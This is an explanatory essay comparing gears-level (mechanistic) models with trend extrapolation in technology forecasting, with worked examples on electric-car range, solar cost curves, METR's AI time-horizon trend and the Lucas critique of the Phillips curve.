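# Gears-level models and trend extrapolation in forecasting transformative technology

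## What a gears-level model of a technology is

A transformative technology is one that would change the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did. People who forecast when such a technology will arrive, or what it will be able to do, mostly use one of two methods. Some use trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured curve, such as the price of a battery year by year. Others model the parts that produce the technology's performance and how those parts limit one another. On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, this kind of model is called a "gears-level model".

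An inside view is a forecast built from the details of the case at hand, and an outside view is one built from how similar past cases turned out. A forecast from a gears-level model is an inside view, but not every inside view comes from a gears-level model, since a person can know many details about a project without knowing how they fit together. Trend extrapolation usually counts as an outside view, even though it relies on the technology's own past rather than on other cases.

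### Boxes of gears

The name comes from *Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017). An opaque box with a gear showing at each end illustrates the idea. If somebody turns the left gear counterclockwise, the right gear could turn either way, and seeing which way it turns reveals almost nothing about what is inside (at most, if the gears stand in a simple row, whether their number is odd or even). Now a man called Joe peeks inside and says the right gear will turn clockwise. With nothing else to go on, Joe's word is decent evidence, and agreement from ten more people like him would be better evidence.

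Now take the lid off. Neighbouring gears turn opposite ways, so anyone can trace the motion along the row, and in Valentine's box the trace ends in "counterclockwise". Joe and the visible gears cannot both be right, however many people agree with Joe. Valentine offers three tests for how far a model has this property:

1. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer from that, and how precisely?
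2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but that one variable has a different value?
3. If you forgot the value of one variable, could you rederive it from the rest?

The closed box does badly on all three, while the open box does well. If the right gear does turn clockwise after all, the model is wrong in one of a few ways. For example, the second gear might sit on a vertical track and slide upward instead of rotating, which a person can check.

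Valentine's tests are rules of thumb, and he doubted that his list was complete. John Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) gives a sharper definition. In its example, a gearbox has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of data points, and the winning algorithm is extremely accurate. It is still a black-box model, meaning that it links inputs to outputs without describing what lies between them. By Wentworth's definition, a gears-level model is one that someone could refute by opening the box, even if it correctly predicted all of the box's external behavior.

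He illustrates this with two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, that behave identically. In a simple row, each pair of meshing gears multiplies the speed by the ratio of their tooth counts. For three gears with N₁, N₂ and N₃ teeth, the overall ratio is (N₁/N₂) × (N₂/N₃) = N₁/N₃, so the middle gear cancels. With five gears, all three middle ones cancel. Both rows have an odd number of gears, so in both the last gear turns the same way as the first. If the end gears match, no amount of data on the cranks and wheels can distinguish the two boxes, but opening them can.

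Wentworth gives three reasons to look inside the box, even for someone who only wants to know about the wheel. First, anyone who can see the gears can immediately predict the wheel's behaviour with confidence. Second, data about the insides give another way to test a model, which helps when outward data are scarce. Third, knowing the insides helps when conditions change. If all the training data come from people turning the crank by hand and somebody then attaches a motor, the contest winner has no basis for a prediction at motor speed. This is a distribution shift, a change that puts a system outside the range of conditions in which its data were collected. Another example would be someone throwing, for the first time, a switch on the box that disconnects the gears. (The economist Robert Lucas made the classic version of this argument, about economic policy, in 1976.) Wentworth grants that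 black-box models can predict very well where data are abundant and nothing is going to shift.

Data on a system's outward behaviour can sometimes yield a gears-level model too, if the modeller brings enough prior knowledge. In the 19th century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. A table of how often each face came up would be a black-box model. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in a 1979 paper that Wentworth retells, instead considered how people make dice. The last cut is hard to make even, so one axis might be slightly short, and the hollowed-out pips make some faces lighter than others. These two asymmetries explained all the bias in the white die's data, with the short axis running between the 3 and the 4. Anyone could check that axis with calipers if the die were found. A forecaster who has only a technology's public record is often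 in Jaynes's position.

### The range of an electric car

Take a car whose battery holds 60 kWh and which uses 0.15 kWh per kilometre. Then

range = battery energy / energy used per kilometre = 60 / 0.15 = 400 km.

The numbers are illustrative but realistic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1374, December 23, 2024* (2024) lists the most efficient car of model year 2024 at 4.17 miles per kWh, or just under 0.15 kWh per kilometre.

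If an owner gets only 300 km, the failed prediction is informative, which is what Valentine's first test requires. Either the battery is delivering 45 kWh instead of 60, the car is using 0.20 kWh per kilometre instead of 0.15, or some mixture of the two is happening, and the owner can measure each separately. On the second test, a range of 500 km with the same battery and consumption is incoherent. On the third, someone who forgets the consumption figure can recover it by dividing 60 kWh by 400 km.

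The model also works under a distribution shift. Even if all the range data so far come from mild weather, it can be used to predict range in winter. A cabin heater that draws 3 kW in a car moving at 60 km/h adds 3/60 = 0.05 kWh to each kilometre, which raises consumption to 0.20 kWh/km and cuts range to 300 km. A more detailed model has more parts, and they constrain one another more. For example, doubling the battery to 120 kWh makes the car heavier. If the extra weight raises consumption by 12 percent (an invented figure), the range in mild weather is about 714 km rather than 800.

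The formula in this example counts as a gears-level model only because people can measure the battery and the consumption independently and find that they don't fit the range. If "energy used per kilometre" were just defined as battery energy divided by range, the formula would be true of any car and would predict nothing. Motor1 lists the 2025 Lucid Air Grand Touring with a 118 kWh battery, a range of 512 miles (824 km) and an efficiency of 128 MPGe, a unit that treats 33.7 kWh of electricity as a gallon of petrol. That efficiency works out at about 0.164 kWh per kilometre, so the formula gives 118/0.164, or roughly 720 km, about 100 km less than the listed range. Either the battery holds some 17 kWh more than its maker says, or the efficiency figure includes electricity that never reaches the battery. The second explanation is correct, because the American rating counts electricity drawn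 from the wall. The wrong prediction therefore pointed to something missing from the model, the electricity lost as heat during charging.

A trend extrapolation, by comparison, starts from a chart of the longest electric-car range on sale each year. In the United States, that range rose from 94 miles in model year 2011 to 516 in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1323, January 1, 2024* (2024). Most of the increase came by 2021, when the best car reached 405 miles (U.S. Department of Energy, *FOTW #1220, January 10, 2022*, 2022). The Lucid Air then raised the maximum to 520 miles in 2022, which was still the record in the U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1375, December 30, 2024* (2024). A straight line through the 2011 and 2022 figures reaches about 636 miles in 2025, but the actual best that year was 512. A 2027 Lucid Air with the same range heads the Cars.com list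 *Electric Cars With the Longest Range*.

We can infer very little from that miss using the chart alone. Perhaps batteries stopped improving, or perhaps carmakers decided that 500 miles was enough and used the improvements to lower prices. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that the median range was still rising, to 283 miles in 2024, which fits the second explanation better. Any value for 2025 would have been compatible with the earlier points. A person who forgot the 2022 figure and averaged the 2021 and 2023 figures would guess 460 miles, which is 60 too low.

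The formula also has a gap, though, because unlike the chart, it doesn't include time. We can use it to calculate how much energy a 1,000 km car would need, say 150 kWh at present consumption, but not when anyone will sell one.

### Whether gears come in degrees

Valentine thinks of gears as a spectrum. For example, his model of his mother has more gears than a stranger's and far fewer than Newtonian mechanics. She likes learning about history, which to a stranger is an isolated fact that could as easily be false. Valentine sees how it fits with why she likes working with herbs and spending time with her family, so if it turned out to be false, he would have to rethink what sort of person she is. But he couldn't derive what she is feeling right now.

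Wentworth disagrees and takes having gears to be a yes-or-no property, as a commenter reports in *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?* (2021), a LessWrong discussion. His reason is that dividing one gearbox into two smaller ones takes a modeller from no knowledge of the insides to some, while later divisions add detail. Once she has checked that the first division is real and that no hidden connection runs between the halves, she can predict how one half will behave when somebody hits the other with a hammer, even if nobody has ever collected data on hammers.

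One reply in that discussion is that the gears are black boxes too. A person can trace motion along a row of gears without considering the quantum mechanics of the metal. It is also hard to find a serious forecast with no internal structure, so a strict yes-or-no test would pass nearly all of them, and it is more useful to ask how much structure a forecast has. The range formula has only two parts, and as it stands both are opaque.

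Both positions fit on a continuum described in the philosophy of science. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) places models on a range from pure black boxes, through incomplete sketches of a mechanism, to ideally complete descriptions. Wentworth cares about whether a model is a pure black box, and Valentine about how far it is from being one.

Valentine's tests and Wentworth's definition also measure different things, which seems to matter more than their disagreement about degrees. Craver uses Balmer's formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen as a case of prediction without explanation. It gives the wavelengths, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), as 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4) for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on. For n = 3 the result is 6562, a red line. Anyone who forgets n can recover it from the wavelength, and it is incoherent to change one and hold the other fixed. The formula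 therefore does well on Valentine's second and third tests, but it is a black box by Wentworth's definition because it contains nothing about the inside of a hydrogen atom. The same is true of a smooth curve fitted to the range chart, where year and range determine each other exactly but nothing represents the battery. Wentworth's definition is therefore safer for telling a trend from a causal model, and Valentine's tests are most useful afterwards, for finding out how tightly the parts of a causal model constrain each other.

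### The older word "mechanistic"

Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought the term "gears-level" added nothing, and proposed "mechanistic", "reductionist" or "causal" instead. Some defenders of the term objected to the tone of "mechanistic", which makes many people think of a bleak view of life. More substantive replies gave examples where the terms differ. Someone who accepts a mathematical proof because she has followed each step has a gears-level understanding of it, and someone who accepts it because an expert did does not, but mathematical proofs don't involve causes. Someone who dismisses a perpetual motion machine because energy is conserved has a rigorous argument, but it doesn't identify which part of the machine fails. One commenter would call that argument mechanistic, perhaps, but not gears-level.

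For technologies the difference is small. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a standard work on mechanisms, defines them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. One of its examples is the sodium channel in a nerve cell. A change in voltage repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped piece of protein, the corkscrew turns, a pore opens, and sodium ions flow in. The activities (repelling, turning, opening) are as much a part of the explanation as the protein is. Valentine requires variables that constrain one another and Wentworth requires claims about the insides, but Machamer and colleagues also require an account of what each part does to the next, and they consider an explanation incomplete wherever that is missing.

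They also answer the worry about opaque gears. Explanations "bottom out", in their phrase, at whatever parts a field treats as unproblematic, and the stopping point differs between fields and changes over time. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and chemical bonds and seldom go down to quantum mechanics. A car designer can stop at the energy stored per kilogram of battery cell, but somebody forecasting that number has to explain it through the cell's chemistry.

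Philosophers call a black-box model a "phenomenal model". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes it as one that covers a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not its internal causal structure. To be more than a phenomenal model, a model has to include some of the internal details. It doesn't need all of them, and the entry stresses that more detail doesn't always make an explanation better.

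### What the gears cost

In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), Wentworth compares the work of figuring out a system's internal mechanism to buying a machine, which costs money at the start and then saves money with every use. His first example is a maze. Most people solve a maze by trying paths and backing out of dead ends, a black-box method that works on nearly any maze. Someone could instead look for a long chain of walls with a single gap in it. Every route from one side of the chain to the other must pass through that gap, whatever the start and finish. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze once, but it saves time over a hundred trips through the same maze.

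If a gears-level model takes G hours to build, and each question then takes g hours with the model and b hours without it, building the model saves time once there are more than G/(b − g) questions. For example, a model that takes 40 hours to build and cuts the time per question from five hours to one saves time if there are more than ten questions. Distribution shifts strengthen the case for building the model, because much of it remains usable after each shift, while someone using a black-box method has to start again.

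Wentworth uses manioc to illustrate the trade-off between gears-level models and black-box knowledge. The root contains cyanide. Indigenous South Americans removed it through an elaborate preparation, without the chemistry to explain why the steps worked. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the steps, and people slowly fell ill. A gears-level model of the danger took enormous effort to acquire, and discarding black-box knowledge because nobody could explain it did real harm. With the chemistry known, though, a cook can test any new recipe for cyanide and a breeder can select for roots with less of it, which was impossible with the traditional knowledge alone. Wentworth concedes that such models often take too much effort to build, and that a start-up with six months of money left should probably not try.

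mr-hire, in *When Gears Go Wrong* (2020), a five-minute talk to LessWrong readers, goes further. He builds gears-level models in his own field and for the few problems that matter most to him, and considers them a waste nearly everywhere else. A person can get 80 percent of the benefit of a body of theory for 20 percent of the effort, he argues, by learning what sort of problem goes in and what sort of answer comes out. For the rest, one can hire somebody. The percentages are a rule of thumb with no measurement behind them, and he told the audience that he was playing devil's advocate. One listener objected that a few core ideas carry over between fields, so that each new model costs less than the one before. Another doubted that anyone can judge whether a theory will help without knowing some of its workings.

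The talk's argument is weaker for forecasting than it first appears, because mr-hire set prediction aside at the start and spoke about solving problems. Someone else's solution is as good as one's own if it works, but a forecast about the next twenty years can't be checked that quickly. His exemption for one's own field also covers anyone who studies a single technology for a living. An analyst who needs rough numbers on fifty technologies within days isn't exempt, and should probably use trend curves.

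### Gears and accuracy

A model can be gears-level and still be false. Valentine explicitly describes a property of maps that is separate from how well they match the territory, and he titles one section of his essay "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness". An incorrect drawing of a row of gears constrains its variables just as tightly as a correct one. It would also give someone the same confidence in contradicting Joe, so Valentine makes that confidence depend on evidence that the map is right.

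Machamer and colleagues describe a model that was intelligible and agreed with the evidence of its day, but was wrong. In the early 1950s nobody knew how cells put the amino acids of a protein in the right order. The physicist George Gamow suggested that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA helix. James Watson, who knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA and not directly on DNA, moved the holes to RNA. In his model, the surrounding bases gave each hole its shape, each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it, and neighbouring amino acids then bonded. Changing a base would therefore change the hole and the protein. Biologists later found that DNA sequences differed a great deal between species, but that the RNA of the ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA sits, was nearly the same in all of them. Nearly identical holes could not produce such different proteins.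 The order turned out to depend on messenger RNA, which Watson's model did not include.

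## How trend extrapolation works and how its errors grow

Trend extrapolation takes five steps: choose a measure, plot its past values on a logarithmic scale, fit a line, extend the line, and attach an error range. The first four are easy. Most research on the method concerns the error range, because a forecast of 15 cents means little to someone who doesn't know whether it is likely to be off by 2 cents or 2 dollars.

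### From a record to a forecast

The price data for solar panels are unusually good. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) and $0.82 in 2013. Dollars per watt is a good measure because a watt is the same thing in both years. The price of a television is a worse measure because televisions improved so much between 1950 and 2000 that they are hardly the same product.

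On an ordinary chart of these prices, the last few decades would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a fall from $1,000 to $500 takes up as much room as a fall from $2 to $1. A price that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line. Its slope, μ, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price. For solar modules since 1980, the slope is about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10 percent a year.

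Forecasters call the formula for such a line Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general version is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt),

where p₀ is the price at the start and t is the number of years since. Extending the solar line from 2013 to 2030 gives 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15 per watt.

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, uses cumulative production in place of time. If x is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, then

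p(x) = p₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b).

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b = 0.322, that factor is 0.80, so the cost falls 20 percent per doubling. A part that costs $100 after the first million units would cost about $51 ($100 × 0.8³) after eight million, three doublings later.

Wright's law and Moore's law often make the same forecast. If cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, Wright's law predicts a 20 percent fall every two years, which is Moore's law with μ = −0.11. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If doubling slows to once every four years, Wright's law predicts a 20 percent fall over those four years, while Moore's law predicts a 36 percent fall. To forecast a date with Wright's law, the forecaster also needs a forecast of production.

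*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) compared these and other formulas on 62 technologies using hindcasts, which test a method by forecasting past events from only the data available before them. Wright's law did best and Moore's law was "not far behind", according to the abstract as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Farmer and Lafond call the result roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also used hindcasts and found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster without production data can therefore extrapolate from time instead with little loss of accuracy.

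### How far off the line will be

Nagy and colleagues also found that errors grew steadily with the horizon, meaning how far ahead a forecast reaches. They fitted each line by regression, which treats every departure from the line as temporary. If this year's price is 20 percent above the line, the regression forecast for next year drops straight back to it. Farmer and Lafond argue that technology costs don't behave this way, and that this made Nagy and colleagues' short-range forecasts less accurate. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

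y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock changes the cost permanently, and later shocks add to it, so the forecast has to start from the latest cost rather than from the trend line. To estimate μ, a forecaster subtracts the first log cost in the record from the last and divides by the number of years between them.

A forecast can then miss because of future shocks or because the estimated slope is wrong. For a record of m yearly changes and a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

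K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the last bracket comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which repeats every year of the forecast and shrinks with a longer record. The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the slope error contributes more than the shocks. The fraction in the middle is there because K is also an estimate.

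For solar modules, K is 0.15 and m is 33. For 2030, τ is 17, so the squared error is 0.0225 × 1.067 × 25.8, or about 0.62. Its square root is 0.79, and e^0.79 is about 2.2. The forecast is $0.15, and a typical miss is a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, which gives a range of $0.07 to $0.33.

The next table gives the size of a typical forecast error for the same K, with the long solar record and with only five yearly changes.

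| Years ahead | 33 yearly changes | 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.0 |
| 10 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 3.2 |
| 20 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 8.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, polyester fibre, beer and DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are not independent and an unusually good year tends to follow another good year. Once they added a correlation between neighbouring shocks, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. However, they set the strength of that correlation at 0.63 to fit the errors, while direct estimates from the records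 averaged about 0.25. The correlation may therefore be partly compensating for something else, such as slopes that changed.

With the correction, a typical forecast error for 2030 is a factor of 2.8, and the 95 percent range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. The chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 is about 5 percent, compared with between 1 and 2 percent under the uncorrected formula.

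These ranges are probably still somewhat too narrow for a real forecaster. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant. One was nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies to drop.

Trend forecasts also don't err in a consistent direction that forecasters could correct for. At horizons above 11 years, progress in Farmer and Lafond's data was slightly slower than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a hindcast of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than either law or the experts had predicted. The review also reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and every actual count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. This was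 a fairly easy test, because it used 44 years of data to forecast four years ahead.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the slope stays the same on average. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

k × (1 − y/L),

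where k is the initial growth rate, y is the current level and L is the ceiling. A technology at 3 percent of its ceiling is therefore still growing at 97 percent of its initial rate.

Three imaginary technologies all start at 1 and initially double every year. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 10,000, and one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
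|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

In year 5 the highest and lowest figures differ by 3 percent, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. By year 15 they differ by a factor of 34. Fitting the curve more carefully can't solve this, because the early data don't show where the ceiling is.

Someone who fits an S-curve in year 5 anyway will get a meaningless ceiling, because when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives this as a reason in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data. The same point counts against the argument that a trend has no ceiling because it hasn't slowed. An estimate of the ceiling has to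 come from outside the curve, for example from physics.

### How often trends break

A technology can also jump far ahead of its own trend. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) and measured each by how many years ahead of the trend it was. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. It has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in 5 years, so the new point is 95 years early. AI Impacts counted anything more than 10 years early as a substantial discontinuity and anything at least 100 years early as a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

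Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 had a large one. Twelve, or 32 percent, had one that was both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. But the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and neither did the energy of particle accelerators.

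The 32 percent is too high an estimate for technologies in general, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It calls the result a loose upper bound. It also found that about 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, a figure that is more useful to someone extending a trend line. Such a jump is rare at any one point, but it can ruin a forecast, and it can't be predicted from the yearly shocks in a random walk.

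Whether a trend broke also depends on which curve is used to extrapolate it and how progress is measured. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate rises as ships get bigger. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

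### METR's time horizons

A trend can go badly wrong without any jump of that kind, and the best-known trend in AI is an example. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes 50 percent of the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks averages the times of the successful attempts. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success against task length to find the length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, not the time the model works, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

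METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the best models had reached about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

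A forecaster who kept the first slope would have expected 50 × 2^(20/7) minutes after 20 months, or about 6 hours. The reported figure was 27 hours, four and a half times as long. The old slope would have reached 27 hours in early 2028, so the result came about 15 months early, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity. But the gap widens every month. Over the following year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by 10.

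The March 2025 paper had already warned that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Even so, extrapolating from March 2025 at the 2024 rate would have given only about 8 hours for November 2026.

This is an awkward case for Farmer and Lafond's advice. In their cost data, forecasts improved as the record got longer, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record they tested on enough technologies. One would expect this if slopes stay fairly constant. They note that a shorter window can be better if the slope drifts. A shorter window would have been better with METR's data, but short windows have large slope errors, as the five-change column above shows.

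Adjusting the slope by judgement is risky too. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, and the old trend implied a bit under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, adjusted that up to 24. In February a new model was measured at about 12 hours. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her first guess. But METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, and her second guess may still prove right for the tasks she had in mind.

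### When the measure moves

That change of tasks is a problem for the whole series, because a trend is only as reliable as the measurements it is based on. METR (2026) had already enlarged its task set in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour result that changed Cotra's mind had a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

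Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

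Most of these errors seem to affect the slope less than they affect the individual horizon estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but an error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. He could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

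The slope is a less certain guide to progress on other work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Both kinds of figure can be right because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most office work. To extrapolate progress on office work, a forecaster would need a long record of AI performance on it, which nobody has yet.

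### Missing records and unknown thresholds

A technology that doesn't exist yet has no record to extrapolate. In 1940 a forecaster could have plotted the energy per kilogram of a century of explosives, and the line would have contained nothing about nuclear fission. A forecaster in this position can only extend the record of something else and argue that it is relevant, or not use trend extrapolation.

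A trend also gives a date only when someone has specified the level it must reach. This is often possible for solar power. If a competing source costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price stays flat, the solar trend reaches that price after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years. But for many questions about transformative technology, nobody knows the level. Suppose that AI could take over most software research once its time horizon is long enough, and that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours. If "long enough" means a month of human work, about 170 hours, the trend reaches it in 10 months. If it means a year of work, about 2,000 hours, the trend takes 22 months, and each further tenfold increase in the required horizon adds another year.

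## Why a trend can fail when its causes change

A trend is the result of causes, such as what engineers are working on, what physics permits and what buyers will pay for. Past data is evidence about the future only as long as those causes keep working the same way. A forecaster who doesn't know the causes can't tell when one of them has changed, and will usually learn of it from the data, after her forecast has failed.

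A trend can continue even when some of its causes change. Computing got cheaper for decades while engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors. A trend that has continued through changes like those probably depends on something more general, such as competition between manufacturers, and a forecaster might reasonably extend it through another similar change. But she needs some idea of which causes matter to judge whether a new change is similar.

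### The Phillips curve

In a classic case from economics, William Phillips observed that inflation and unemployment were negatively correlated (Cochrane, *Friedman 1968 at 50*, 2018). Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment lower indefinitely by accepting higher inflation. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) traced this trade-off to a 1955 forecasting model and found it, little changed, in all the forecasting models of the 1970s.

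In the late 1960s Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman each argued that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment existed only while inflation took people by surprise. Essential Scholars (2022) explains Friedman's view with an example in which prices rise by 5 percent when people expect 2 percent. Employers have agreed to wages that assumed 2 percent, so labour is cheap relative to the goods it produces, and they hire more workers. At the next wage round everyone expects 5 percent, and the boom ends. Unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, which includes people who have left one job to look for a better one.

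In symbols,

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ),

where u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a is the strength of the response to a surprise. The next table uses invented values, u* = 5 percent and a = 0.5, and assumes that people expect whatever inflation was the year before. The last column comes from a line, u = 6 − 0.5π, that a statistician would have fitted to a long period in which people always expected 2 percent.

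| Year | Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Unemployment on the fitted line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |

The fitted line is accurate in years 1 and 2. In year 3 the government keeps inflation at 5 percent, but this no longer reduces unemployment. To bring unemployment back down to 3.5 percent and hold it there, the government has to let inflation rise to 8 percent and then 11. When it gives up in year 6, inflation and unemployment are both high, a combination called stagflation, and the line is off by 4.5 percentage points. The same formula produced every row, but the statistician left expected inflation out of the line because it had never changed.

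Something like year 6 happened in the 1970s. Lucas and Sargent (1979), in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, describe the first major American depression since the 1930s, with inflation above 10 percent. The government was running large deficits and expanding the money supply quickly. The standard doctrine predicted that these policies would bring rapid growth and low unemployment, and Lucas and Sargent call those predictions "wildly incorrect".

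### Lucas's general argument

Lucas argued that the problem went far beyond the Phillips curve. The forecasting models of the time had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y describes the economy, x includes the government's policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of parameters that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist changes x and leaves θ alone. But θ summarises decisions that people made while they expected the old policy. A new policy changes what they expect and therefore what they decide, so θ changes too.

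His simplest example is consumer spending. In Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share k of their lasting income and ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who sees only total income and spending will then measure that an extra dollar of income raises spending by

k × (variance of lasting income) / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income).

If k is 0.9 and lasting income varies three times as much as temporary income, measured spending rises by about 68 cents for each extra dollar of income. Suppose the government then starts paying one-off rebates at irregular intervals, until temporary income varies as much as lasting income. The measured figure falls to 45 cents, although people are still following the same rule. A minister who expected 68 cents of spending from each dollar of rebate would have greatly overestimated the effect.

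Lucas praised the models' short-term accuracy but argued that it was irrelevant to choosing a policy. Forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947 and kept re-estimating their equations. When an equation's recent forecasts had been too high, they shifted it down by the average error. These practices work well for near-term forecasts because θ usually drifts slowly, but they don't help predict what would happen under a policy nobody has tried. Lucas pointed out that such a model can have small errors over the next few months and unlimited errors in the long run.

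Lucas wrote in a footnote that some parameters drift for reasons unrelated to expectations, and that the effect of technological change on production is probably well described by a random walk. Farmer and Lafond later made a similar assumption about costs, so their error range already includes ordinary drift of this sort. Lucas's objection applies when a cause changes systematically, as when a government starts to exploit a relation it had left alone.

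### Testing the deeper models

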